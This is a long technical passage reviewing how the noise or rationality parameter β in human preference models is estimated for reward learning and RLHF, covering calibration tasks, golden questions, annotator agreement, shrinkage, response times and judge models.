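Inconsistent answers may sometimes be deliberate, though we have so far treated them as signs of error. In 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same question several times in a row, telling them in advance that it would repeat. A large majority still changed their answer at least once. They can hardly have forgotten what they had just chosen, and many seem to have mixed their answers deliberately. In later work with Paul Healy and Kirby Nielsen, Agranov found that people who mix their answers in one kind of task also tend to do so in others.

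Someone might deliberately mix their choices because neither option seems clearly better, or to hedge. These choices are not mistakes by the person's own standards, and choosing more carefully would not remove them. The logit model has no separate term for deliberate mixing, so it treats it as either a small reward gap or a low β.

The difference affects estimates from repeated labels. Suppose an annotator has a 10% error rate on most pairs but deliberately splits their answers evenly on the hardest fifth. Two labels for the same pair would agree about 76% of the time. A researcher who attributed every disagreement to error, and assumed the same error rate on every pair, would estimate that rate at 14%.

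Deliberate mixing also complicates the evidence on complexity. In the largest of Enke and Shubatt's datasets, people answered each question five times in a row, much as in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, and Enke and Shubatt accept that some of the inconsistency may be deliberate. Deliberate mixing is less likely to explain the errors in their $10 task, where one answer was correct and hedging could not improve the chance of the bonus.

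### Using an old estimate for a new labelling task

None of these experiments had annotators compare language model outputs, so they can't be used to convert β from one labelling task to another. They do suggest that β is unlikely to be the same across tasks. Suppose a developer measures β = 2 on short factual answers, then collects labels for long proofs, where β is lower by a factor of seven, as in the lottery example. If the developer still assumes β = 2, they will expect annotators to be right 88% of the time at a reward gap of 1, but the annotators will be right only 57% of the time. The developer will also treat each label as if it were seven independent ones.

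Adjusting β for the size of the rewards is also difficult. With money, the experiments support dividing β by roughly four when all the amounts are four times as large, at least for modest sums. But this works because money has a natural zero, which the learned reward for an essay lacks. Without one, there is no way to tell whether one essay is 10% better than another or twice as good.

An old estimate is more useful for judging which annotators are more reliable than for setting the level of β, since Eckstein and colleagues found that differences in reliability between annotators partly carry over. Developers need to measure the level of β separately for each kind of prompt, and again if annotators switch from comparisons to ratings. Measuring it again is also worthwhile once new annotators have had some practice. If the new measurement relies on repeated labels, letting annotators abstain,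 as Saravanan and colleagues suggest, would also give them less reason to mix their answers on purpose.

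## Calibrating on tasks where the reward is known

In a calibration task, the researcher tells people which reward to pursue, so the sizes of the reward gaps are known. Gaurav Ghosal, Matthew Zurek, Daniel Brown and Anca Dragan turned this idea into a procedure in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. The researcher collects feedback on the known reward and finds the β that makes that feedback most probable, as in the earlier example with 100 choices, then collects feedback about an unknown reward and infers that reward with β held at the fitted value.

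Ghosal and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on simulated people in a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles. A reward function gives each of four colours a value, and a path earns the values of the tiles it crosses. The simulated people gave three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, they steered through the grid themselves. In a comparison, they chose between two finished paths. In an emergency stop, they saw a planned path and picked where to halt it. In all three, β sets how strongly the choice responds to reward.

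For each kind of feedback, the researchers fitted β to five responses on each of four calibration rewards. They then collected five responses on a new reward, used them to calculate the probability of each of 1,000 candidate reward functions, and took the probability-weighted average. They found the best policy for this average reward function and measured its regret, which is the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the policy misses. If random behaviour earns 0 and the best possible policy earns 100, a policy that earns 80 has a regret of 0.2.

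They compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with the true value. When people were very noisy, so that the default was too high, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true value. A default that was too low did little harm.

Twenty comparisons determine β only roughly. A comparison is most informative about β when the person gets it right about 92% of the time, but even 20 such comparisons would leave a standard error of about a third of β. Reducing that to a tenth of β would take about 230 of them. Ghosal and colleagues report an average error of 0.06 for comparisons, which is far smaller than 20 comparisons would allow at β = 1, so it probably comes from much lower values of β or from positive and negative errors cancelling out. A rough estimate is still useful when the default could be wrong by a factor of ten.

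### Why overestimating β does more harm

Suppose the true reward gap is 1 and the true β is 1, so the person picks the better option 73% of the time. The learner compares the true reward function with an alternative that assigns both options the same reward. Under the alternative, every label has a probability of 50%, so a correct label can at most double the odds in favour of the true function. A mistake reduces those odds by a factor that grows without limit as the learner's assumed β increases.

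| Assumed β | Odds after a correct label | Odds after a mistake | Average change in log-odds per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 1.12 | × 0.88 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | × 1.24 | × 0.76 | +0.08 |
| 1 | × 1.46 | × 0.54 | +0.11 |
| 2 | × 1.76 | × 0.24 | +0.03 |
| 4 | × 1.96 | × 0.04 | −0.40 |

*Effect of one label on the odds of the true reward function against an indifferent rival, when the true β is 1.*

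Setting β to half its true value wastes about a quarter of the evidence, while setting it to twice the true value wastes about three quarters. At four times the true value, the average label counts as evidence against the true reward function, so more data makes the problem worse.

This asymmetry arises because the candidate reward functions have a fixed size. Ghosal and colleagues considered only colour values whose squares add up to 1, so the learner could not shrink the reward to compensate for a β that was too high. An ordinary RLHF reward model can shrink its rewards, so the warning applies to RLHF mainly when β is wrong for only some labels, or when something else limits the size of the rewards.

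Underestimating β also moved the inferred colour values further from the true ones, though this error did not show up in the regret. A low β leaves many candidate values plausible, and averaging them pulls the estimates towards zero.

### Three propositions about a wrong β

Ghosal and colleagues support the asymmetry with three propositions. The first is that if a person never errs, the true reward function maximises the likelihood whatever β the learner assumes. That would make underestimating β safe. But the proof compares only exp(β · reward of the chosen option) across reward functions. The likelihood is this term divided by its sum over all the options, and that sum can differ between reward functions.

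The omission matters even when all candidate reward functions have the same size. Suppose a red tile is worth 0.6 and a blue one 0.8, and an error-free person prefers a path because it crosses one more red tile. At β = 1, this choice has a probability of 65% under the true function and 73% under a rival that assigns 1 to red and 0 to blue, so the rival has the higher likelihood.

The proposition does hold if all candidates assign the same set of values to the options and differ only in which option gets which value. The sum is then the same for every candidate, and no candidate can give the chosen option a higher value than the true function does. In each comparison, the gap between the two options' values must therefore be the same size under every candidate, and only its direction can differ.

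More data does not always solve the problem. Suppose an error-free person cares more about blue tiles than red ones, but paths vary twice as much in their number of red tiles as blue, with independent, normally distributed differences. Even with unlimited choices, as the assumed β approaches zero, the weights of the best-fitting reward function of size 1 approach 0.95 for red and 0.32 for blue, so red appears to matter three times as much as blue. The simulations probably would not reveal this error, because the four colours in the gridworld play similar roles.

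The second proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. The proof covers only the extremes, β = 0 and β growing without limit, and confidence can fall between them. Suppose two equally likely candidate reward functions rate the chosen option higher than the alternative, one by 1 and the other by 2. Their probabilities become 45% and 55% at β = 1, but return almost to 50-50 at β = 5. The proposition is more reliable when candidates disagree about which option is better.

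The third proposition is that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function decreases exponentially as the assumed β rises. The proof correctly gives an upper limit that shrinks exponentially, but the likelihood itself can rise first. Suppose one of ten options is worth 1, the person picks one worth 0.9, and the other eight are worth nothing. The probability of that choice is 10% at β = 0, 37% at β = 5 and 12% at β = 20. With only two options, the likelihood falls from the start, as the proposition suggests.

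### Using β as a stand-in for bias

Real people also err systematically, so Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three biases. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, people with an extremal bias focused on the most intense moment of a path, and optimistic or pessimistic people misjudged how likely good outcomes were. All followed the logit rule with β = 1, but applied it to their distorted values.

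For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias, but not under optimism. When the simulated people had both myopia and extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one, and 0.05 with the true model of the biases. With standard errors around 0.1, the last two are hard to tell apart, but the true bias model did clearly better in many other settings. Fitting β also helped with comparisons made by myopic people, but only when the degree of myopia was within a narrow range. It made little difference for emergency stops.

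Fitting β helps because it makes the learner give less weight to biased feedback. It works best if the same β suits both the calibration reward and the unknown one. For myopic people, the fitted β was nearly the same for every reward function. For optimistic people, it varied much more, and when the bias was strong, no combination of β and reward reproduced the behaviour well. For extremely myopic people, β was stable and the fit was good, but nearly every candidate reward explained the behaviour equally well, so the learner could not identify the right one.

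Calibration tasks can also measure bias. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, asked 34 people to correct a simulated car's steering during 12 pre-recorded drives. A planning algorithm computed the right steering at each moment. A neural network then learned each person's style, such as steering too far or too late, and adjusted their corrections to compensate, improving them by 63%. A single β could not do this, because it can only reduce the weight of a late correction, not move it earlier.

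Schrum and colleagues assume that a person's errors follow the same pattern across tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) relies on a similar assumption to learn biases from behaviour, and calls it key but very strong.

### Which kind of feedback to request

Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β, even when people were equally rational in both. Demonstrations were more informative only at high β, although a person giving one picks from all possible paths and not just two.

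Suppose there are 100 possible paths, and only two of them would reveal much about the reward. Someone who chooses almost at random will demonstrate one of those two only about 2% of the time, whereas a comparison can offer both as the options. Someone with a high β will usually demonstrate the best path, which shows that it is better than the other 99. That demonstration can provide up to 6.6 bits of information, while a single comparison provides at most one.

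β therefore matters twice when a learner chooses its own questions: once in choosing what to ask, and again in interpreting the answer. In one simulation, people had a β of 10 for comparisons, 1 for stops and 0.1 for demonstrations. A learner that assumed 1 throughout did badly mainly because it asked the wrong questions. In another, the learner assumed 10 throughout when the true values were all 1 or less, and demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback. It then did badly mainly because it trusted the answers too much. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons is therefore not always the best one.

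In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback in ten environments, and many of the models performed well. But they simulated the feedback, so their results do not show how noisy people are when they give each kind.

### A test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tried their procedure on seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which stayed on screen throughout. The researchers fitted β on four of the functions and inferred the fifth, holding out each function in turn, for 35 trials in all.

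Fitting β reduced regret when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02), and especially when it chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). When it used comparisons alone, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34), because people made few mistakes.

The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding unless the person pressed a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour, so they could work out the answer by arithmetic. The study therefore shows that fitting β helps when one kind of feedback is much noisier than the default value implies, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The error bars are also calculated as if the 35 trials were independent, although each person supplied five. If the significance tests do the same, the p-values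 are probably too small.

A bigger limitation is that the "unknown" reward was hidden only from the learner. The researchers had told people to pursue that reward too, so the study does not test whether a β estimated on an assigned reward still applies when people act on their own values.

### Assigned rewards and people's own values

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can "incept" a reward into someone's head. People might err more with an assigned reward than with their own because they forget or misunderstand it, or less because applying a displayed formula is easier than deciding what they value.

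People who understand a reward may still use it in different ways when they choose. For *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, researchers taught 50 people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 choices between short stretches of driving. Most reward-learning methods assume that people compare the total reward in each stretch. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away from it have the same total, but most people would prefer the first. A model based on how far each stretch fell short of the best possible driving predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. A researcher who calibrates β on summed rewards would therefore mistake sensible choices for noise.

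The wording of the question can have a similar effect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a similar game. When the question was "Which path do you prefer?", 54.8% of choices agreed with summed rewards. When the question was which path had "better immediate outcomes", 65.2% did. If the difference in summed reward were the same for every pair of paths, the second figure would imply a β more than three times as high, though both groups had learned the same reward. Each group had only nine people, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

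People trained to apply a rule choose more consistently, but they don't necessarily agree with the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to compare summed rewards and ten to compare the best final score still possible. Both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. But when asked to rate how often they agreed with it from 1 to 7, the first group averaged 4.2 and the second 6.3. A β measured this way describes how reliably people follow instructions, which may differ from how reliably they express their own preferences.

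The training also carried over unevenly to a new game. Among people trained on summed rewards, 86% of choices followed the rule, compared with 60% in an untrained group. For the other rule, the figure was 73% with or without training.

Instructions can also change what people pay attention to. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the reward its own β, with one set of values for unguided demonstrations and another for demonstrations in which people focus on particular features when asked. This avoids assuming that calibration and ordinary feedback are equally noisy. However, the researchers tuned the values on simulated feedback, so they are not evidence of how much instructions change real people's β.

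The problem may be worst for questions about values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer such questions without a settled opinion. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. A calibration task gives everyone a definite reward, so an annotator could have a high β on it and still answer questions about harm without a settled opinion.

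Paying people according to the assigned reward makes them less likely to ignore it, but doesn't make the task resemble a judgment about harm. Enke and Shubatt paid this way with their $10 prize, whereas Ghosal and colleagues paid by the hour.

### Test questions in annotation projects

A more natural approach is to hide calibration questions among ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring each annotator's reliability with "golden questions", whose answers the developer already knows. One of its models is the logit choice model with a separate β for each annotator, estimated by maximum likelihood. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which also studies how to monitor annotators, cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

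They recommend that golden questions have clear answers and look like the rest of the task. To find such questions, they pick the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they checked, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of its most confident tenth of pairs. They suggest using a few tens to a hundred golden questions.

An experiment with 90 annotators compared golden questions, which are realistic test questions with known answers, with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all their golden questions right were more accurate on ordinary questions than those who missed at least one, and this gap was larger than the one for the obvious checks. This suggests that realistic test questions are better at identifying reliable annotators, but the comparison doesn't estimate anyone's β.

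To estimate β, a developer needs to know the size of each reward gap as well as the right answer. A reward model's scores can supply the gaps, but its developers usually fitted them with β fixed at 1. An annotator's estimated β is then relative to that of the people who labelled the reward model's training data.

Very easy questions are also poor for estimating β. A question that an annotator gets right 99.9% of the time provides only about a tenth as much information about β as one they get right 92% of the time. Mistakes on very easy questions are mostly trembles. It is better to include some moderately difficult questions too, as long as experts agree on the answers. For example, a developer could take a correct answer, insert one factual error in one copy and three in another, and ask annotators to judge accuracy alone. The copies would then have a known gap in accuracy, although annotators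 might not treat three errors as three times as bad as one.

Golden questions can also change the behaviour they measure. Annotators who get a bonus for passing a test have a reason to put in just enough effort to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that under this incentive the variance of the test result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, rather than exponentially, as it would if effort were fixed. At that rate, going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

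Choosing questions with clear answers also excludes questions that reasonable people disagree on. Developers can therefore use golden questions to measure care and competence on factual or technical prompts, but they have no equivalent answer key for people's values.

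## Estimating noise from preference data alone

Several research groups have tried to estimate noise from ordinary preference data, without knowing the true rewards. Choices determine only the product of β and the reward gap, so each method has to make an assumption in place of the known reward. None of the methods can recover the absolute level of β, but they can suggest which labels are noisier than others. They differ mainly in what they allow the noise to depend on.

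| Noise may depend on | Data needed besides the choices | Assumption that replaces a known reward |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | Who gave each label, with overlap between annotators | Annotators share a reward and err independently |
| The annotator's characteristics | A profile of each annotator | The characteristics affect noise but not taste |
| The comparison, through response time | How long each choice took | For the same person and kind of task, faster choices mean larger gaps |
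| The comparison, through a judge model | A second model's score for each label | The judge can recognise the mistake |

### Comparing annotators with one another

The simplest approach assumes that all annotators share a reward and gives each one a constant β. Yamagata and colleagues estimate the ratios between the β values together with the rewards. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) sets up the same problem for crowdworkers and a fixed list of items, where the aim is to estimate each worker's β and each item's reward from the choices.

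Agreement between annotators makes this possible without an answer key. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label the same large set of pairs once. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all the reward gaps are the same size. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Chloe on 62%, and Ben and Chloe on 59%. If Ana is right with probability a and Ben with probability b, and they err independently, then

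2 · (their agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1) · (2b − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.24 for Ana and Chloe, and 0.18 for Ben and Chloe. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so Ana is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 65% for Chloe. From their log-odds, Ana's β is about 1.6 times Ben's and 3.5 times Chloe's. When the gaps vary in size, the method has to fit the rewards at the same time, but it still relies on which annotators agree with each other.

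The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would mean that Ana is right only 10% of the time. Three annotators who were usually wrong would agree with one another just as often as three who were usually right, so the analyst has to assume that most people do better than chance. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* allows β to range from −1, for an adversarial worker who tends to pick the worse item, through 0, for a spammer who labels at random, to 1. Distinguishing adversaries from spammers is useful because only an adversary's labels become informative when reversed.

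Limiting β to between −1 and 1 does not fix its unit unless some worker's β is at one of those limits. If the most reliable worker has β = 0.5, doubling everyone's β and halving all the rewards keeps β within the limits and fits the preferences equally well. The paper also calls a worker with β = 1 "perfect", although that worker still picks the worse option 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1.

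Mistakes that annotators share cause a worse problem. Suppose Ana and Ben both like long answers, so they tend to make the same mistakes and agree on 84% of pairs. Their accuracy and their agreement with Chloe stay the same. The calculation now estimates Ana's accuracy at 98%, Ben's at 86% and Chloe's at 63%. Ana and Ben look more reliable because they share a bias, so their labels get too much weight in the fitted reward. If most annotators liked long answers, the method would treat the few who didn't as noisy.

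Yamagata and colleagues tested their algorithm on advice about which actions an agent should take, and used the estimated utilities as rewards for training policies. This worked better than assuming everyone is equally rational. In their setting, several people give feedback on shared utilities, whereas language-model annotators often judge entirely different prompts. A reward model then has to link one person's labels to another's, and its mistakes on one annotator's prompts will look like that annotator's noise.

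### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Even 20 comparisons give only a rough estimate of a person's β, and many annotators supply fewer. Statisticians often deal with this by shrinkage, which moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the person has supplied less data. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to people who rate language-model answers from 0 to 100. The method does not estimate β, but how each person uses the rating scale:

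rating = α_j · (reward model's score) + b_j + error

The slope α_j is the number of rating points that person j gives for each extra unit of reward, and the offset b_j is the rating they give at a reward of zero. Raj writes the offset as β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter. The method first fits a line to each person's ratings, then replaces the fitted slope with

ω_j · (own slope) + (1 − ω_j) · (average slope), where ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

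Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes across people, and V_j is the squared standard error of this person's estimated slope. Suppose the average slope is 10 and true slopes have a standard deviation of 4. Someone whose own ratings give a slope of 20, with a standard error of 4, gets ω = 0.5 and a final slope of 15. If the standard error were 8, ω would be 0.2 and the final slope 12. The offset is adjusted in the same way.

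Raj tested this on 1,394 people from the PRISM dataset, each with at least six ratings. With a single line for everybody, the typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points. Separate lines reduced it to 23.7, and shrinkage to 23.3. Shrinkage did worse than the single line at around three ratings per person, but began to beat it at five. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the single line.

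Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Shrinking them alone reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for shrinking offsets and slopes together. But when someone compares two answers, their offset shifts both ratings equally and cancels out, so most of what the method corrects has no effect on choices. The method also left the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences unchanged at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a person's scale does not change which answer scores higher.

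The slopes are more closely related to β. If people chose whichever answer they would rate higher, and everyone's ratings had errors of the same size, then someone with twice the slope would have about twice the β. But errors can differ in size too. Someone who uses only the middle of the scale, but very consistently, has a low slope and could still be a reliable judge. With ratings, unlike comparisons, the slope and the size of the errors can be measured separately.

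A similar approach could stabilise estimates of β. It would help most with annotators who happen to make no mistakes, because maximum likelihood gives them an infinite β. But it would need a different formula, since Raj's assumes continuous ratings with normally distributed errors. On MultiPref, a dataset of ordered preferences, the actual improvement was 0.5%, compared with the 18% forecast under those assumptions. Shrinkage also makes some people's estimates worse, as it did for 28% of people in Raj's data, and the harm can be greatest for those with unusual slopes and few ratings.

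### Choosing whom to ask

Once developers know how noisy each annotator is, they can decide who should judge the next pair. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that sending every pair to the most reliable annotator is often a mistake.

Suppose we know that answer A is better than answer B, but not by how much. An annotator who never errs will pick A whether the gap is tiny or huge, so the label adds nothing. An annotator who sometimes errs will do so more often when the gap is small, so the error rate is evidence of the gap's size. An annotator who always guesses will err half the time whatever the gap, so we again learn nothing about its size.

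The table compares two questions. In the first, A is equally likely to be better or worse than B by 1. In the second, A is equally likely to be better than B by 1 or by 2. Fully answering either question takes one bit of information.

| Annotator's β | Is A better or worse? | Is A better by 1 or by 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.003 |

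*Average information from one label, in bits.*

The annotator with β = 5 is by far the best at identifying the direction of a reward gap, but the one with β = 2 provides about ten times as much information per label about the gap's size. That is still very little, so measuring the size of a single gap takes dozens of labels from any annotator. In practice, a learner combines evidence from many pairs that share features.

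Barnett and colleagues turn this into a rule. Before each question, the learner calculates how accurate its beliefs about the reward would be, averaged over each annotator's possible answers, and asks the annotator with the highest expected accuracy. They tested the rule on 21 simulated reviewers, with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. Over 100 questions, the rule beat asking a reviewer at random, always asking the most rational one, and always asking the one with β = 1. The β of the best reviewer to ask fell as the learner gathered evidence, because it first needed to learn which features people liked and later how much they liked them.

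The rule treats every β as known, so an error in β directly affects the estimated gap. Ratios from a joint fit would be enough if the learner's initial beliefs about the rewards use the same unit. The reviewers also had identical tastes. Real people's tastes may differ, so a vote for B may come from someone who actually prefers B, and the learner would wrongly conclude that A is only slightly better.

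### Noise that depends on annotator characteristics

An annotator who has labelled only two or three pairs has almost no record to learn from, but a developer may know their age, education or experience with language models. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let β depend on such characteristics, written x:

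β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ₁ψ₁(x) + γ₂ψ₂(x) + …

The analyst chooses the functions ψ in advance. For example, ψ₁ could be 1 for people over 55 and 0 for everyone else. The analyst then estimates the coefficients γ from the data, along with a reward function that all annotators share. The idea comes from the scale differences in Fiebig and colleagues' model of consumer choice, but here known characteristics explain those differences.

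ψ₀ has no coefficient to estimate, and this is what fixes the unit. Without ψ₀, doubling every γ and halving every reward would leave all the choice probabilities unchanged. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore require that ψ₀ is not zero everywhere. That condition is necessary, but not sufficient by itself. Suppose ψ₀ is always 1 and the other functions include an indicator for every age group. The indicators add up to 1 for each person, so suitable changes to the γ coefficients can double everyone's β after all. The analyst has to leave one group out as a baseline. A further assumption in the paper, that the data carry enough independent information about the reward parameters, excludes such cases.

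Fitting the model is harder than fitting an ordinary reward model, because β and the rewards multiply each other. For instance, β = 1 with a gap of 2 fits exactly as well as β = 2 with a gap of 1, but halfway between them, β = 1.5 with a gap of 1.5 gives a product of 2.25 and fits worse. The loss is therefore not convex, and a search can get stuck. If either the rewards or the γ coefficients stay fixed, however, the loss is convex in the other. Liu, Lu and Sun use this in an alternating algorithm:

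1. Holding everyone's β fixed, take one gradient step to improve the rewards. Labels from people with a higher β usually have more influence.
2. Holding the rewards fixed, take one gradient step to improve the γ coefficients. If people over 55 pick the higher-scoring answer more often than the model predicts, their coefficient rises.
3. Repeat until the estimates settle.

The printed update formulas omit ψ₀, so anyone implementing them should put it back. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that the estimates approach the true values if the search starts close enough to them, the characteristics and the answers are varied enough, and the two sets of parameters interact only weakly. They also derive confidence intervals for the rewards and for γ.

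In simulations with five parameters, the 95% intervals contained the true value 95–96% of the time. The true parameters were all between 0.25 and 0.5, but the intervals were on average 2.5 wide with 200 comparisons and 1.3 wide with 600. The simulated annotators were also unlike most real ones, because the chosen formula gave half of them a negative β. Their characteristics therefore separated those who tended to pick the better answer from those who tended to pick the worse one.

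For a test on real data, Liu, Lu and Sun built 42,306 comparisons from the PRISM ratings. They represented the answers with fixed features from a small language model, OPT-1.3B, and described the annotators with 38 features.

| Characteristic | Estimated effect on β |
|---|---|
| Aged 35–44 | +0.188 |
| Aged 45–54 | +0.252 |
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 |
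| Male | +0.053 |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 |
| Unsure whether they had used a language model directly | −0.079 |

*Selected coefficients, in units set by the feature whose coefficient is fixed at 1.*

The age pattern reverses the one in the Dutch lottery experiment, where older people trembled more. This may be because the tasks were very different, or because this model assumes everyone shares one reward. Under that assumption, β measures how well a group's choices agree with the reward fitted to the whole sample. A group with different tastes gets a low β however carefully its members choose, and a group with stronger preferences gets a high one. A developer who used these estimates could end up giving less weight to minorities because they disagree with the majority.

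The reported intervals also look too narrow. The one for people aged 35–44 is only 0.009 wide. If β is about 1 for this group, even 42,306 ideally informative comparisons, all from people of that age, would give an interval about 0.03 wide. Many of the comparisons come from the same person or share an answer, which should widen the intervals further.

The characteristics can also be statistically significant yet predict individuals poorly. Raj checked six of them in the same dataset and found that only gender was related to how people used the rating scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. Similarly, in the Dutch data, characteristics such as age and education explained little of the variation in trembles.

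Liu, Lu and Sun also used their reward intervals to choose between answers. For each of 805 prompts, a language model wrote up to 128 candidates. Standard best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest estimated reward. Their pessimistic version picks the one whose interval has the highest lower end, which avoids answers that score well only because the estimate is uncertain. A separate reward model scored the pessimistic choices 0.7–2.2% higher than the standard ones at all five values of N. The pessimistic version scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons with standard best-of-N and three variants of it. Both methods in each comparison used the same reward model with varying β, so the experiment shows a small benefit from allowing for uncertainty but does not test whether modelling β helped.

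### Response times

Response times might show that one person found a particular pair easy and another found it hard, which characteristics cannot show. In the drift-diffusion model, which is common in psychology, people collect noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough. When the gap between the options is large, the evidence builds up quickly in one direction, so the choice is fast and accurate. Accuracy in this model follows the logit formula exactly, with β proportional to how much evidence the person waits for.

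The table compares a hasty annotator with a careful one who waits for twice as much evidence and is otherwise identical.

| Reward gap | Hasty: average time | Hasty: accuracy | Careful: average time | Careful: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 s | 50% | 40 s | 50% |
| 1 | 9.2 s | 73% | 30 s | 88% |
| 4 | 4.8 s | 98% | 10 s | over 99.9% |

*Predictions of a drift-diffusion model with β = 1 for the hasty annotator and β = 2 for the careful one.*

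Each annotator is faster on easier pairs, but a choice that takes 10 seconds is a toss-up for the hasty annotator and nearly certain for the careful one. A slower annotator may be more careful, so response times indicate the gap in reward between two answers only when they come from the same person. Longer answers also take longer to read, whatever the gap.

*ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), is designed to address this problem. It compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator on texts of similar length, and uses only their order. For each comparison, the gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the other answer's reward. The method ranks each group from fastest to slowest and fits rewards that make comparisons with larger gaps likely to rank first. It always places an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero last, which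 pushes the chosen answer's reward above the other's in every real comparison.

With two comparisons, the faster with gap s₁ and the slower with gap s₂, the probability of the observed ranking is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) · exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

Gaps of 2 for the faster choice and 1 for the slower give a probability of 49%, and swapping the gaps gives 22%. The second factor is the ordinary logit probability, so a comparison in a group of its own is trained on in the usual way. The method therefore uses response time as extra evidence about the size of the gap and never estimates β.

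In simulations, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues gave each group of comparisons its own response speed. ResponseRank matched the ordinary logit method with 61–83% as much data. A method that assumed the same fixed relationship between response time and the gap between options for everyone did worse than one that ignored response times.

Ranking by real response times gave no useful gain on MultiPref, even within annotators and groups of similar length. The dataset contains labels from 227 crowdworkers, with four labels for each comparison. The workers also rated the strength of their preference, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and wrote justifications, all of which added to the recorded time. The researchers suggest that this hid the relationship between response time and preference strength. Very fast labels are another problem, because someone who clicks at random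 without reading will look like someone with strong preferences.

Other signals of preference strength worked better in the same dataset. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four workers agreed improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 3 percentage points over the ordinary method. Ranking by agreement also reached the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer preference pairs, although each pair needs several labels. Using the workers' ratings of their preferences as "slight" or "clear" improved accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, even random rankings beat the main baseline, so some of the gains there probably come from the ranking loss preventing overfitting.

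Response times are most likely to help when annotators only have to choose, the software records the time of each choice separately, and each annotator labels enough similar pairs to compare. Response times cannot correct a bias, because people can be quick and confident about a wrong answer.

### Asking a judge model

The judge model that Horter and colleagues use reads the prompt, both answers and the annotator's choice, and produces a score D between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label then gets

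β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where θ is the score at which β falls to one half, and k sets how suddenly it falls. In the main experiment, θ = 0.40 and k = 30, so β is 0.95 at a score of 0.3 but only 0.05 at 0.5. The formula behaves almost like a switch that keeps or discards each label. These β values come from the judge's opinion and the chosen settings, and the annotators' choices are not used to estimate them.

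Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy. CogBias has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases, and they used 29 of those biases. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They then created four labels for each question themselves, rather than collecting labels from people. Three marked the biased answer as preferred, and one marked the correct answer as preferred.

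| Training | Correct answers on CogBias |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4% |
| β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% |

The model did about as badly with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or chosen at random for each question, as it did with β = 1. The logit model predicts this at any positive β, because most of the labels share the same mistake. On BRU, the judge's β values raised accuracy from about 10% to 49%, though the test set had only 21 questions. Training on CogBias with the judge did not significantly change accuracy on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness.

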